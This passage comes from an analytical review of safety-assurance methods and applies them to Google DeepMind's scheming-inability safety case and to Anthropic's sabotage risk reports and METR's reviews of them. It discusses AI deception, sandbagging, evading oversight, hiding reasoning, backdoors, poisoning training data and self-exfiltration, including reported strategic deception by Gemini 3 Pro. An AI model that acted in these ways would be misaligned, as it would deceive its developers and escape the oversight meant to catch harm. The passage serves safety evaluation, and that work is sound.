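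The steering defeater is true, so argument cannot remove it. The engineers give the cut-off unit its own position sensor, so that it also cuts the motors when the drone goes too far past the software boundary. They then have to repeat the cut-off tests, because the drone would now be falling while moving towards the fence. The flight logs show no interruptions to the satellite signal, but the drone has not yet flown near every tank, so that doubt stays in the case as residual.

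Diemert, who has prepared and reviewed many cases in industry, reports that doubts found this way delayed at least one high-risk piece of infrastructure. But the number of doubts ("defeaters") a team has eliminated is a poor measure of safety, because the team can list many easy ones and still miss an important one.

Reviewers also need to know how the team found and answered each defeater. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) warn in *Defeater Cards* that poor records make an audit easier to game. They derived 16 criteria for documenting a defeater from a survey of 46 papers and designed a card to meet them. The card records who raised the doubt, what it is, when and where it applies, why it matters and how the team dealt with it. The refinery's card for the satellite signal might list the untested tanks and require a new check whenever the company builds another tank. They tried the cards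 in two case studies but left user studies for later, so it is still unknown whether the cards help reviewers find more flaws.

### Assurance 2.0 and indefeasibility

Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, gives a rule for when to stop searching for doubts. The justification for deploying the system must be indefeasible, meaning that reviewers have examined the objections thoroughly enough to be confident that no credible remaining doubt could change the decision. Other doubts may remain if someone has assessed them, consciously accepted them and recorded that acceptance.

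Assurance 2.0 also requires deductive steps wherever possible, as Rushby had proposed. If the sub-claims and side-claim make the claim above them likely but not certain, there must be some unstated way for it to be false, and Bloomfield and Rushby want the author to find that way and write it down.

While a defeater is unresolved, the claim it affects counts as "unsupported", and so does every claim that depends on it. Even a confirmed defeater usually removes only the engineers' reason for believing the higher claims, including the top-level one, and does not show that those claims are false. A drone that needs eight metres to stop might still stay inside the fence, for example because it never flies close to the edge.

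An Assurance 2.0 case introduces evidence with two claims, the first stating what someone measured and the second what the measurement means. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the difference with the US Army Air Force's problem of where to add armour to its aircraft in the Second World War. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald recommended armour where the holes were fewest, although the figures seemed to favour the fuselage, because planes that had been shot down were missing from the data. The holes showed where a plane could be hit and still return. For the drone, the measurement is "it stopped within five metres in 40 trials", and the meaning is "it stops within five metres on every permitted flight". The engineers have to explain why the trials are representative enough to support the second claim.

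The two methods also treat the satellite doubt somewhat differently. Diemert leaves engineers to judge whether a residual doubt is acceptable. Assurance 2.0 rates the risk by how likely the doubt is to be justified and how bad the consequences could then be. If the drone would drift over the road without a signal, the risk is "significant" and the engineers have to eliminate or reduce it. If they program the drone to land at once when it loses the signal, the risk may become "negligible". "Minor" doubts fall in between. Each is tolerable on its own, but they need to be counted because a hundred might be too many even if ten are acceptable.

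At the end, the evaluators write a "sentencing statement" that sets out their understanding of the system, their assessment of the case and their decision.

The standard's weak point is the word "credible". Before anyone thought of the steel tanks, the reviewers might have sincerely declared the drone's case indefeasible. The standard makes reviewers look harder for doubts, but they cannot use it to judge whether they have looked hard enough. The standard is also harder to meet for learned systems, which may lack a design that explains why they should be safe, although outside reviewers have applied Assurance 2.0 to Google DeepMind's inability case.

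### What a piece of evidence is worth

To weigh a piece of evidence, a reviewer can ask how much likelier it is if the claim is true than if the claim is false. The answer is the likelihood ratio:

P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false).

Multiplying the odds on the claim by this ratio gives the new odds. I. J. Good and Alan Turing used the logarithm of the ratio in their wartime codebreaking.

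Suppose the reviewers think it equally likely that the drone does or does not stop within five metres in every permitted wind. If it does, a set of calm-day trials has a 90% chance of a clean result, allowing for the odd measurement error. If it doesn't, the trials still have a 60% chance of a clean result, because most of the trouble appears only in wind. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. A clean result therefore changes the odds from 1 to 1 into 1.5 to 1, and belief in the claim rises from 50% to

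1.5 / (1.5 + 1) = 60%.

Trials near the wind limit give much stronger evidence. If a drone with poor brakes had only a 5% chance of passing them, the ratio would be 0.9 / 0.05 = 18, and a clean result would raise belief from 50% to about 95%.

Repeating the calm-day trials adds very little evidence. An assessor who treated ten clean sets of trials as independent would multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times and reach 98% confidence in the claim. But a drone that has passed one set will probably pass the next nine whether or not it can brake in wind, so the likelihood ratio for those nine is close to 1. The best second piece of evidence is a result that, given the first, would be unlikely unless the claim were true.

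Confidence can be high after a poor test if it was already high before. If the engineers were already 95% sure of the brakes, a clean result from trials on a calm day would raise their confidence to 97%. A manager who saw only the 97% would not know that the trials had added almost nothing.

Reviewers can sometimes improve the ratio without asking for more tests. In an invented example from Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report, a correct program passes its tests 98.5% of the time and a faulty one passes 33% of the time, a ratio of about 3. Too many faulty programs pass because the testers often have a poor reference for deciding whether an output is right. If they first check that the specification is clear enough to test against, the faulty program's pass rate falls to 13% and the ratio rises to about 7.5. Starting from even odds, a pass would then justify 88% belief that the program is correct,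 instead of 75%.

These probabilities are subjective, and Bloomfield and Rushby do not insist that reviewers write them down. Just asking how likely the same test result would be if the system were unsafe can expose a weak test.

### How doubts add up

Suppose that a claim depends on ten sub-claims, all of which must be true, and that the reviewers have 5% doubt about each. The doubt about the whole can then be as high as

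10 × 0.05 = 50%.

This upper limit holds however the sub-claims are related, and the doubt reaches it if no two of them could be false together. If they are independent, the doubt is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

At the other extreme, the ten sub-claims might be false only if they share a single fault, which would make them all false at once. The doubt about the whole would then be only 5%. If the reviewers don't know how the sub-claims are related and want no more than 5% doubt overall, they have to reduce the doubt about each one to 0.5%.

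Both calculations yield low confidence in large arguments. Bloomfield and Rushby consider an argument with four levels, in which each claim rests on three sub-claims and a side-claim, giving 256 items at the bottom. If confidence in each item is 99%, multiplying the confidences leaves less than 8% confidence in the top-level claim, and adding the doubts leaves none.

Engineers nevertheless have good reason to trust airliners, which are approved on a great deal of evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that these calculations ignore the backups in aircraft control systems and the systems' ability to correct a brief error, usually within a few cycles. Each extra item in an argument also lowers the calculated confidence unless the assessor adjusts for it, even though engineers trust two small steps more than one large one. This counts against software built to civil aviation's stricter levels,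 which require developers to justify an intermediate layer of detailed requirements. By 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommended either calculation for general use.

### The dispute over numerical confidence

Other researchers have proposed more elaborate calculations. Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve of them for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Most inventors had supported their method with a single example that gave a plausible answer, and only two methods had been assessed empirically. Where they could, Graydon and Holloway reproduced the inventor's example and then varied it to see whether the answers stayed plausible. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve methods.

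In a method by Xingyu Zhao and colleagues, the conclusion that a system is safe depends partly on having a complete list of hazards. When Graydon and Holloway reduced confidence in that list from 99.9% to 0.01%, the calculated confidence in safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Other methods, including Ayoub and colleagues', can hide one very weak sub-claim among many strong ones.

Averaging also makes the result depend on how the author divides the argument. Two sub-claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If the author splits the first into ten smaller sub-claims, each also at 95%, the average rises to 90.9% without any new evidence. Graydon and Holloway concluded that such methods needed more validation before anyone used them to help decide whether to field a critical system.

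Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the methods try to do two jobs at once. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers first resolve the defeaters and check that the argument is sound, and only then calculate confidence. If confidence that a hazard list was complete were only 0.01%, nobody would accept it as complete, so reviewers would never get to the calculation. They consider the averaging example contrived, because an assessor who divided a test campaign into ten parts should have less confidence in each part than in the whole.

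In their 2025 method, the calculation also depends on how the sub-claims support the claim. They work through one example with three sub-claims, at 90%, 85% and 80% confidence.

| How the three sub-claims support the claim | Calculation | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, and their relation is unknown | Add the doubts | 55% |
| All must be true, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
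| Each builds on the ones before | Multiply, after raising the second and third to 89% and 95%, given the earlier ones | 76% |
| Each covers a separate, equally important part of the problem | Take the average | 85% |
| All address the same concerns | Take the highest | 90% |
| Each independently addresses concerns about the whole claim | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

Some sub-claims build on each other. For example, to take a dangerous AI function offline within a week of a new kind of cyberattack, a company has to detect the attack, revise the safety case and then remove the function. With confidence of 48%, 81% and 56% in these steps, the confidence that all three succeed is 22%.

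Depending on which row of the table the reviewer chooses, the same three numbers give a doubt of anywhere from 0.3% to 45%, so the choice can matter more than the evidence. It is also easy to get wrong. Averaging is correct if only one of three situations will arise, such as calm, wind or rain on a single flight. But if the claim is that the drone copes with all three, confidence in it cannot exceed 80%, the confidence for the least certain situation.

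Another of their examples gives an odd result. Testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and a separate analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two are independent, multiplying the doubts gives 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply by 90%, their confidence that the two really are diverse and independent, and get 89.5%. That is lower than the confidence from testing alone, even though the analysis found nothing wrong. If independence fails, the reviewer still has the 95% from testing, so the combined figure should be about

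0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95% ≈ 99%.

Bloomfield and Rushby answer the counterexamples about absurdly weak sub-claims, but their answer relies on reviewers to recognise an unsound argument. They support it with reasoning and worked examples rather than the controlled experiments or historical studies that Graydon and Holloway wanted. They recommend the numbers mainly for comparing arguments and deciding where more evidence would help most. That seems reasonable, but a figure of 89.5% should not be the only basis for deciding whether the drone flies.

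Reviewers can also weigh doubts without using numbers. In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) object that a probability does not show how well the person who assigned it understood the subject. They mark a claim true or false only if the evidence is consistent and unambiguous, comes from a trusted source and was produced by a sound method, or if someone can control or monitor the claim as an assumption. Otherwise they mark it "uncertain".

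Hafver and colleagues use a rule under which a single doubt makes an argument's top-level claim uncertain. They apply it to a program that looks for cracks in photographs of a structure. The program finds as many cracks as experts do in the same photographs, but experts might find more when they inspect the structure in person, so the top-level claim is uncertain. The rule prevents strong evidence elsewhere in the argument from hiding a gap, but it treats trivial and serious gaps alike. They have not yet tested the rule on real cases.

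### How well reviewers do the job

All these methods depend on people to think of the doubts and judge the answers, and there is reason to expect mistakes. A standard psychology question asks how likely someone who tests positive is to have a disease, when 1% of people have it and the test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. The correct answer is about 9%, but Bloomfield and Rushby report that the average answer in experiments is 85%. They suggest that people are reporting how strongly the test supports the diagnosis instead of how probable the diagnosis is. Those subjects were not safety reviewers, but a reviewer who made the same mistake could badly misjudge how likely a rare fault is.

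Evidence about safety reviewers themselves is scarce. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analyse a 2024 study by Viger and colleagues, who had a language model write 171 defeaters for two industrial assurance cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. Two safety experts scored how well each defeater explained what the flaw was, where in the case it lay and why it mattered. They gave 0 for a missing or unacceptable explanation, 1 for a generic one and 2 for a specific and reasonable one.

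Rohlinger and colleagues measured the experts' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance.

| What the experts scored | Cruise control | Large Hadron Collider |
|---|---|---|
| What the flaw is | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Where it lies | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Why it matters | −0.02 | 0.15 |

The experts gave the same score to 42 of 75 defeaters on why the cruise control flaws mattered, slightly fewer than chance would produce. Kappa makes their agreement look worse than it is, because both experts gave the top score to at least two-thirds of the defeaters. They would often have agreed by chance, so a modest number of differences was enough to bring kappa down to zero. They still disagreed on 44% of the defeaters, and two experts are too few to show whether this is typical.

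For both systems, each expert rated about 70% of the AI's explanations of why a flaw mattered as specific and reasonable, and almost none as unacceptable. But a reasonable explanation can still describe a flaw that does not exist. One defeater was that nobody had analysed the inner workings of the cruise control's radar and machine-learning system. It received 2 for reasoning but 0 for location, because the AI did not identify the claim it challenged. The scores do not measure how many genuine flaws the AI missed, and newer models may do much better.

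Rohlinger and colleagues also trained a program to score defeaters automatically. Its average F1 score was 0.84, where 1 would mean a perfect match with the expert scores. They trained it on defeaters that the two experts had scored alike, so it learned to imitate their shared judgement and would repeat any mistakes they shared more consistently than the experts themselves.

Diemert worries about automation more broadly, arguing that much of a case's value comes from the thinking its authors do while writing it. Using AI to suggest extra doubts seems safer than using it to write the case, because an unhelpful suggestion mostly wastes reviewers' time, but reviewers may stop looking for doubts themselves.

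The most important unknown is what share of serious flaws reviewers miss. The experiments, surveys and interviews that Bloomfield and Rushby cite mostly explore users' opinions and experiences, which cannot reveal flaws those users never noticed. The Nimrod case shows that reviewers can miss obvious dangers, but a single accident cannot show how often they do. Researchers could estimate this by planting known errors in realistic assurance cases and counting how many reviewers find.

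That rate determines how much a clean review should raise confidence in an argument. Suppose reviewers pass 90% of sound arguments. If they also pass half of the seriously flawed ones, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 and raises belief that the argument is sound from 50% to 64%. If they pass only a tenth of the flawed ones, a pass raises belief from 50% to 90%. In the first case, a second clean review would raise belief from 64% to 76% if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent, but would add almost nothing if they tended to miss the same flaws. The refinery would therefore gain more from a second reviewer who knows about radio signals around steel tanks than from another expert on brakes.

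## Google DeepMind's inability case and its outside review

In May 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, which contains a safety case for the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model. They argued that the model lacked the abilities it would need to do severe harm by scheming, whatever its aims were. They did not try to show that it was aligned, meaning that it pursued the aims its developers intended. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examined the argument using Assurance 2.0 and concluded that it had important gaps.

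### The argument, premise by premise

The diagram of the case states the top-level claim broadly, as the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The argument is that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. Stealth is the ability to get around oversight unnoticed. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting the model runs in.

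Phuong and colleagues considered three threats from a model used inside the company: sabotage of the company's code, research or decisions. They justified the stealth requirement by arguing that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. For situational awareness, they cited expert consensus, mainly an essay by Ajeya Cotra and a paper by Richard Ngo and colleagues on how misaligned models might deceive their developers.

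They also published many doubts about their own case. Barrett and colleagues list 20 defeaters and credit ten of them to Phuong and colleagues.

| Premise | Support in the case | Doubts credited to the case's authors |
|---|---|---|
| People under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm | "Threat modelling and examples" | None |
| Oversight of the model will be at least as strong | Comparison with employees | People may not keep up with large volumes of AI-written code; weaker oversight is cheaper |
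| The model would need as much stealth as a person | Comparison with employees | It may work faster, have more opportunities, or have a skill its reviewers cannot follow |
| It would also need basic situational awareness | Expert consensus | None |
| The stealth tests reflect real stealth | The design of the tests | The tests may be too hard or too specific |
| The model does worse on them than people do | Test results | There are few human results, and they are noisy; the model's scores may understate its ability |
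| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic awareness | The design of the tests | The tests may be too hard or too specific |
| The model fails them | Test results | The model's scores may understate its ability |

Because the model has to lack only one of the two abilities, the case has two chances to succeed. Suppose that a reviewer is 80% sure that the model lacks the stealth and, independently, 80% sure that it lacks the awareness. The reviewer can then be

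1 − 0.2² = 96%

sure that it lacks at least one. But if either ability were enough for severe harm, the case would have to show that the model lacked both, and confidence in that is only 0.8² = 64%.

Barrett and colleagues argue that either ability could be enough. For example, a prompt may give the model facts about its deployment, so it would not have to work them out. The 96% is also too high if the model might be sandbagging, because sandbagging would undermine both sets of test results.

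### The tests and their results

The case uses five stealth tests and eleven tests of situational awareness. In each stealth test, the model has to reach a devious goal without raising suspicion. In one, it works as a customer support agent and can close more tickets by breaking the rules, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them.

The awareness tests measure whether the model detects and uses facts about its own setup. In one test, a setting limits how much text the model can produce at a time, and the model must detect the limit and change the setting to complete a long task.

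Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two of the five stealth tests and two of the eleven awareness tests, according to Google DeepMind's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, solved one of four stealth tests and three of the eleven awareness tests, according to the company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

Gemini 3 Pro had 50 attempts at each test. A model that failed all 50 could still have a true success rate of almost 6%, by the 3/n rule. A model that engineers use all day would have far more than 50 opportunities.

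Phuong and colleagues applied their conclusion to the model's "immediate successors" within four months. Barrett and colleagues consider this limit too informal because it isn't tied to a measurable change in the model. Stealth draws on planning and understanding what others believe, and both make a model more useful. Google DeepMind is therefore working to improve some of the abilities that its case relies on the model lacking.

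### How the reviewers worked

Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months. Together they had expertise in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. Robin Bloomfield co-developed Assurance 2.0 and co-wrote the paper, so the review provides little evidence of how well the method works without its inventors.

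They had little contact with Google DeepMind. Phuong clarified the intended top-level claim before they started, and the company had an opportunity to comment on a draft near the end. The work went roughly as follows:

1. Each reviewer read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that the group would not settle on one view too early.
2. They examined the case's purpose, scope and logic. Two reviewers each took one half of the argument and then criticised the other's work.
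3. They built their own model of the system and its surroundings.
4. They brainstormed ways in which a model could cause severe harm and developed four of them.
5. They weighed the test results and checked whether the cited literature supported the premises.
6. They wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the case does not justify its conclusion.

Many of the problems were evident in the first step. Barrett and colleagues say that with closer contact, they might have quickly rejected the case and asked for the missing information before doing the remaining steps. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the case authors' confirmation bias. But their counter-cases show only that the case has not ruled out severe harm.

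### Undefined harm, system and setting

The case sets no threshold for severe harm. Elsewhere, Google DeepMind had described severe incidents as ones that "significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers set theirs at losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties, based on New York's RAISE Act and a British government scale for security risks. They think that until society agrees on a definition, a developer has to state the scale of harm its claim covers. That seems reasonable, since a company can say how much harm it has ruled out and still let others decide how much is tolerable.

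It is also unclear what "the model" includes. The reviewers' diagram of a deployed system has eleven components, including the language model, its memory, its tools, the monitors and the people who approve its work. They say the tests cover only the language model. That is somewhat overstated for Gemini 3 Pro, which Google DeepMind tested with added software for planning and reflection. Even so, a model with tools and a memory of earlier sessions may have information and abilities that the same model lacked in a short test.

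The setting is just as vague, because the case covers "internal deployment", which could mean within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search. Barrett and colleagues rated the criticality as high because the possible harm was severe, the exposure was substantial on either reading, and nobody had shown that people could reliably stop the harm once it began. They note that a similar rating in aviation or the car industry would require the most stringent evidence.

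Some of the routes to harm that the reviewers developed do not require a scheming model. Staff might gradually hand over so much work that they no longer understand their own systems. An employee might mistakenly give a model far too much access, and the model might then cause an outage through ordinary error. Stealth and situational awareness would make such harm easier but are not necessary. The reviewers call the examples of employee error "moderately plausible" without additional defences, which is their judgement rather than a measured rate.

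### Do accidents refute the premise about oversight?

The case sets its bar for stealth at top human level because it assumes that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" for this premise, but Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph comparing AI with employees. They then offered two main counter-examples to the premise.

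In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

Knight Capital's loss is less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, so only the CrowdStrike outage qualifies. Both incidents were accidents, and their relevance depends on how broadly one reads the case. The premise is false if taken literally, because CrowdStrike's staff caused severe harm while working under ordinary oversight. The reviewers also understood that Google DeepMind had deliberately worded the top-level claim broadly because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The CrowdStrike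 outage is strong evidence against that assumption.

Most of the paper makes the narrower claim that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming. The CrowdStrike outage weakens the support for this claim. Reviewers see a software change but not the motive behind it, so a process that approves a disastrous mistake might also approve deliberate damage. The outage does not refute the claim, because nobody at CrowdStrike was trying to deceive a reviewer.

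The accident does not show how likely that is. Suppose a company approves a million changes a year and one causes a disaster. A saboteur would probably succeed more often than once in a million attempts but might still fail nearly every time. To support its premise, the case would need evidence of how often the controls stopped people who tried to do harm.

Barrett and colleagues mention a more relevant example in an appendix. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion after a trader concealed unauthorised bets. The trader acted deliberately, and the loss was well above the threshold. The case doesn't precisely define top human-level stealth, so Google DeepMind could reply that the trader, or any other successful saboteur, must have had it. The premise needs a definition that someone could apply to a person without knowing whether their sabotage had succeeded.

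The comparison with employees is also doubtful, which is the second counter-case. Models work faster than people and can produce more than anyone has time to read, and tired or trusting reviewers may approve the work anyway. Many copies of one model may also make the same mistake together. In one of Google DeepMind's own stealth tests, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection. The case also does not specify who reviews the model's work, who can stop it or how quickly. The comparison is more convincing for a model that drafts a few changes a day for one engineer than for thousands of copies working at once.

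### What the test results support

Barrett and colleagues graded the support from the test results on a five-step scale, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They did not publish likelihood ratios because the numbers would have been highly subjective and the tests overlap.

| Claim | Support for the stealth claim | Support for the awareness claim |
|---|---|---|
| The tests are a good guide to the ability | Moderate | Weak |
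| The model does poorly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability in real use | Weak | Weak |

The deployment decision depends on the bottom row. One reason for the weak grades is that the eleven awareness tests amount to only about three distinct tests. In nine of them, the model has to notice that it cannot finish a task without changing a configuration file. The other two concern a broken tool and information in logs. Gemini 3 Pro made one of its clearest gains on the test about logs, so a score of three out of eleven may understate the range of problems the model can handle.

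Barrett and colleagues judged that only two of the five stealth tests, one about covering up an action and one about a monitoring system, meaningfully supported the claim. Failure on the customer support test may only mean that the model plans badly. They read the remaining two tests as weak evidence against the claim.

Sandbagging, or failing on purpose, is a particular problem for the awareness tests because a model that recognised its situation could do it. A low score is therefore good evidence of low awareness only if the model has too little awareness to sandbag, which makes the reasoning partly circular. Phuong and colleagues acknowledged that the model could sandbag, but according to the review they used no technique to reduce sandbagging and did not estimate how much it could change the result. Barrett and colleagues fault the case for having no "proof" that the model was not sandbagging.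 Proof is a very high standard, but a developer could at least test how far the scores rise when it tries harder to draw out the model's abilities.

In the first counter-case, the reviewers also argue that tests of a model's outward behaviour can never be enough for a system this dangerous, because such systems typically need a failure probability of about one in a billion. This figure matches civil aviation's target, but the reviewers give no unit for it. Their objection does not depend on the figure, because sixteen overlapping tests could not show that a model meets even a much looser limit.

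### Process evidence and the reviewers' recommendations

Nearly all the evidence in the case is product evidence. The third counter-case is that product evidence cannot justify deployment without evidence about the developer's processes. Someone has to check that the test software works and that the model has not tampered with it. The developer also has to show that it will maintain its oversight under commercial pressure and that its safety staff are competent.

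An inability case must also account for changes to the model. Google DeepMind ran the stealth and awareness tests on "a similar earlier version" of Gemini 3 Pro. It expected the final version to perform similarly because general capability tests found no material change. Those tests are some evidence, but a reviewer would want to know whether they could detect a change in stealth.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that a developer give reviewers the following:

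- the decision that the case supports, and the exact system and deployment it covers
- a list of hazards, with numerical risk targets and an assessment of the risk that remains
- the full design of each test, including how the developer set the pass marks and whether it tried to prevent sandbagging
- the weakest parts of the argument, and the changes that would invalidate it
- access to run tests independently where possible, or at least to sample logs and monitor outputs.

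They advise reviewers to make their own list of risks before reading the developer's, so that the developer's view does not limit theirs. They are less enthusiastic about formally weighing the evidence. The two people who did it found it made them examine the tests from different angles, but the results were "not directly useful". They also want the organisation, not named employees, to be the author of a case that supports deployment, because the organisation is responsible for the decision and criticism is easier to give and accept when it isn't directed at individuals.

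### A deployment decision or research?

Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had meant it as exploratory research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which may be unfair to a research paper. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* called its misalignment thresholds exploratory and "intended for illustration only", and gave no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. The reviewers praised the case's clear structure, its thoughtful tests and the decision to publish them, and said its gaps reflected the state of the field.

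There is also evidence that the company relied on the case's conclusion. The document describing Gemini 2.5 Pro for users cites the case. The technical report's summary includes the test results, and the report concludes from that summary that the model is unlikely to pose a significant risk of severe harm.

The clearest example is from November 2025, when Google DeepMind used the inability argument to discount evidence of actual deception by Gemini 3 Pro. Outside testers found that the model had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". The company's experts accepted that this could affect users but judged severe harm very unlikely, because the model was "insufficiently capable of stealth and situational awareness". The report that gave this judgment also described the inability approach to misalignment as exploratory.

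Google DeepMind also had evidence beyond its own sixteen tests. Outside testers agreed that Gemini 3 Pro was unlikely to be capable of causing catastrophic harm on its own by sabotaging AI research inside the company, which supports the company's judgement about one of the three threats. Even so, it is fair to judge an argument by the standard for deployment once a developer uses it to set aside a warning about a released model.

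### Google DeepMind's later practice

The review reports no comments from the company on the draft. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) addresses some of the same problems, but it was not a reply to the published paper, since it appeared on 17 April, six days before the earliest dated version of the review.

The new version makes stealth and situational awareness a "tracked capability level". Once a model reaches it, the company will periodically assess the remaining risk from misalignment. It will deploy the model to the public, or for high-risk work inside the company, only if it judges that risk acceptable. High-risk work includes building security infrastructure and automating AI research. This gives the tests a definite role in deployment decisions and makes the term "internal deployment" less vague.

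The level also refers to a model's ability to circumvent "basic oversight mechanisms", which appears to be a lower threshold than top human-level stealth. Barrett and colleagues had recommended either lowering that threshold or strengthening the argument about oversight.

The framework also distinguishes "significant" from "severe" harm without giving a figure for either. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, calls the definition of the new level "notably vague" and says it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached it. The framework requires a full safety case only at higher capability levels, where a model greatly speeds up or automates AI research.

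The reviewers also noted that the case covered what the model could do but not what it tended to do. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes tests of such tendencies on three later models. In some tests, the prompt gave the model a hidden goal, such as securing legal personhood for language models, and the model then had an opportunity to sabotage code. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) includes an alignment assessment alongside the one for the tracked level. It also includes a broader assessment of loss of control, with sections on its scope and key assumptions, both of which the reviewers had found missing or unclear in the 2025 case.

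These additions matter most once a model reaches the tracked level. Under the framework, a model below all the capability levels is acceptable because it "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to serious harm. That is still an inability argument, so the company has to show that its tests would reveal those capabilities if the model had them.

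## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

Like Google DeepMind, Anthropic relies on what its models cannot do, but it also offers evidence about how they tend to behave and how it monitors them. It set out this case in a series of risk reports between October 2025 and August 2026. METR reviewed several of these reports in whole or in part. It agreed each time that the risk was low or very low, but increasingly doubted that Anthropic's evidence and reasoning were enough to show this.

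### A risk report instead of a safety case

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what the company must do as its models become more capable. In 2025 the policy required an "affirmative case" about misalignment once a model passed a certain threshold. Claude Opus 4, then the company's most capable model, had not passed it, so Anthropic wrote a pilot report as practice.

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) say they avoided the term "safety case" in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* because it might imply that they had met a predetermined level of risk. They meant only to describe the risk as they saw it. Because the report sets no target, a reader who accepts all of it still can't tell whether the risk is acceptable. The report also gives no probability, because Anthropic's staff did not understand the possible routes to harm well enough to agree on one.

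The pilot report concluded that the risk of sabotage was "very low, but not completely negligible". Sabotage here means misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It excludes harm that people deliberately cause using a model.

### The pilot's three claims and nine pathways

Anthropic (2025) made three general claims about Opus 4:

1. It is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
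2. On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one interaction to the next.

Anthropic cited capability tests and everyday mistakes to support its claim about reliability. Opus 4 sometimes got two-digit sums wrong, and it tried to receive payments at account numbers it had made up. Earlier models had similar problems. Anthropic argued that if Opus 4 was only pretending to be unreliable, models must have gone quickly from being really unreliable to being highly competent and able to hide it.

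Three tests supported the claim about concealment. In SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete a harmful side task during an innocent main task without being caught. When Opus 4 could reason at length before acting, it could not avoid mentioning the side task. In another test, it had to do machine-learning research badly on purpose. It usually either did the work adequately or sabotaged it so obviously that a weaker model could catch it. The last test required sabotage rare enough to escape spot checks but frequent enough to happen at least once. Opus 4 did extremely poorly in the conditions most like real use. Anthropic was not highly confident that it had drawn out the model's full ability in any of these tests.

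The evidence about goals came mainly from an alignment audit, which looks for signs of misaligned behaviour, and from monitoring the model in use. Anthropic also cited trials with "model organisms", models that researchers train to misbehave to test whether auditors notice.

These general claims are less reassuring about harm that a single action could cause, so Anthropic also examined nine specific pathways. A model might do all safety research half-heartedly, or sabotage chosen parts of it. It might help future misaligned models by hiding backdoors in code or poisoning their training data. It might leak the company's secrets, escape to outside computers or keep running inside the company without permission. It could also sabotage research at another large developer or decisions in a major government. Anthropic was least able to rule out leaks, but considered them the furthest from direct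 catastrophic harm. Its August 2026 report dropped that pathway and kept the other eight.

### How METR graded the pilot

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses the report's claims on three measures. Analytical rigour is whether the reasoning supports the claim. Adequacy of information is whether Anthropic presented the evidence clearly, without gaps that a little more information would fill. Agreement is whether METR believes the claim, based on evidence from the report or elsewhere.

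METR also grades each problem it finds. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but does not, in METR's view, affect the key conclusion. A critical issue probably affects the key conclusion. For rigour and information, METR rates a claim "sufficient" if it has at most minor issues, "non-critical" if it has a significant issue and "critical" if it has a critical issue.

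| Claim in the pilot | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 adds very little catastrophic risk | Non-critical | Non-critical | Agree |
| It is unreliable at complex tasks | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| It cannot reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Non-critical | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
| It is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals | Non-critical | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
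| Targeted sabotage of safety research adds little risk | Sufficient | Non-critical | Agree |
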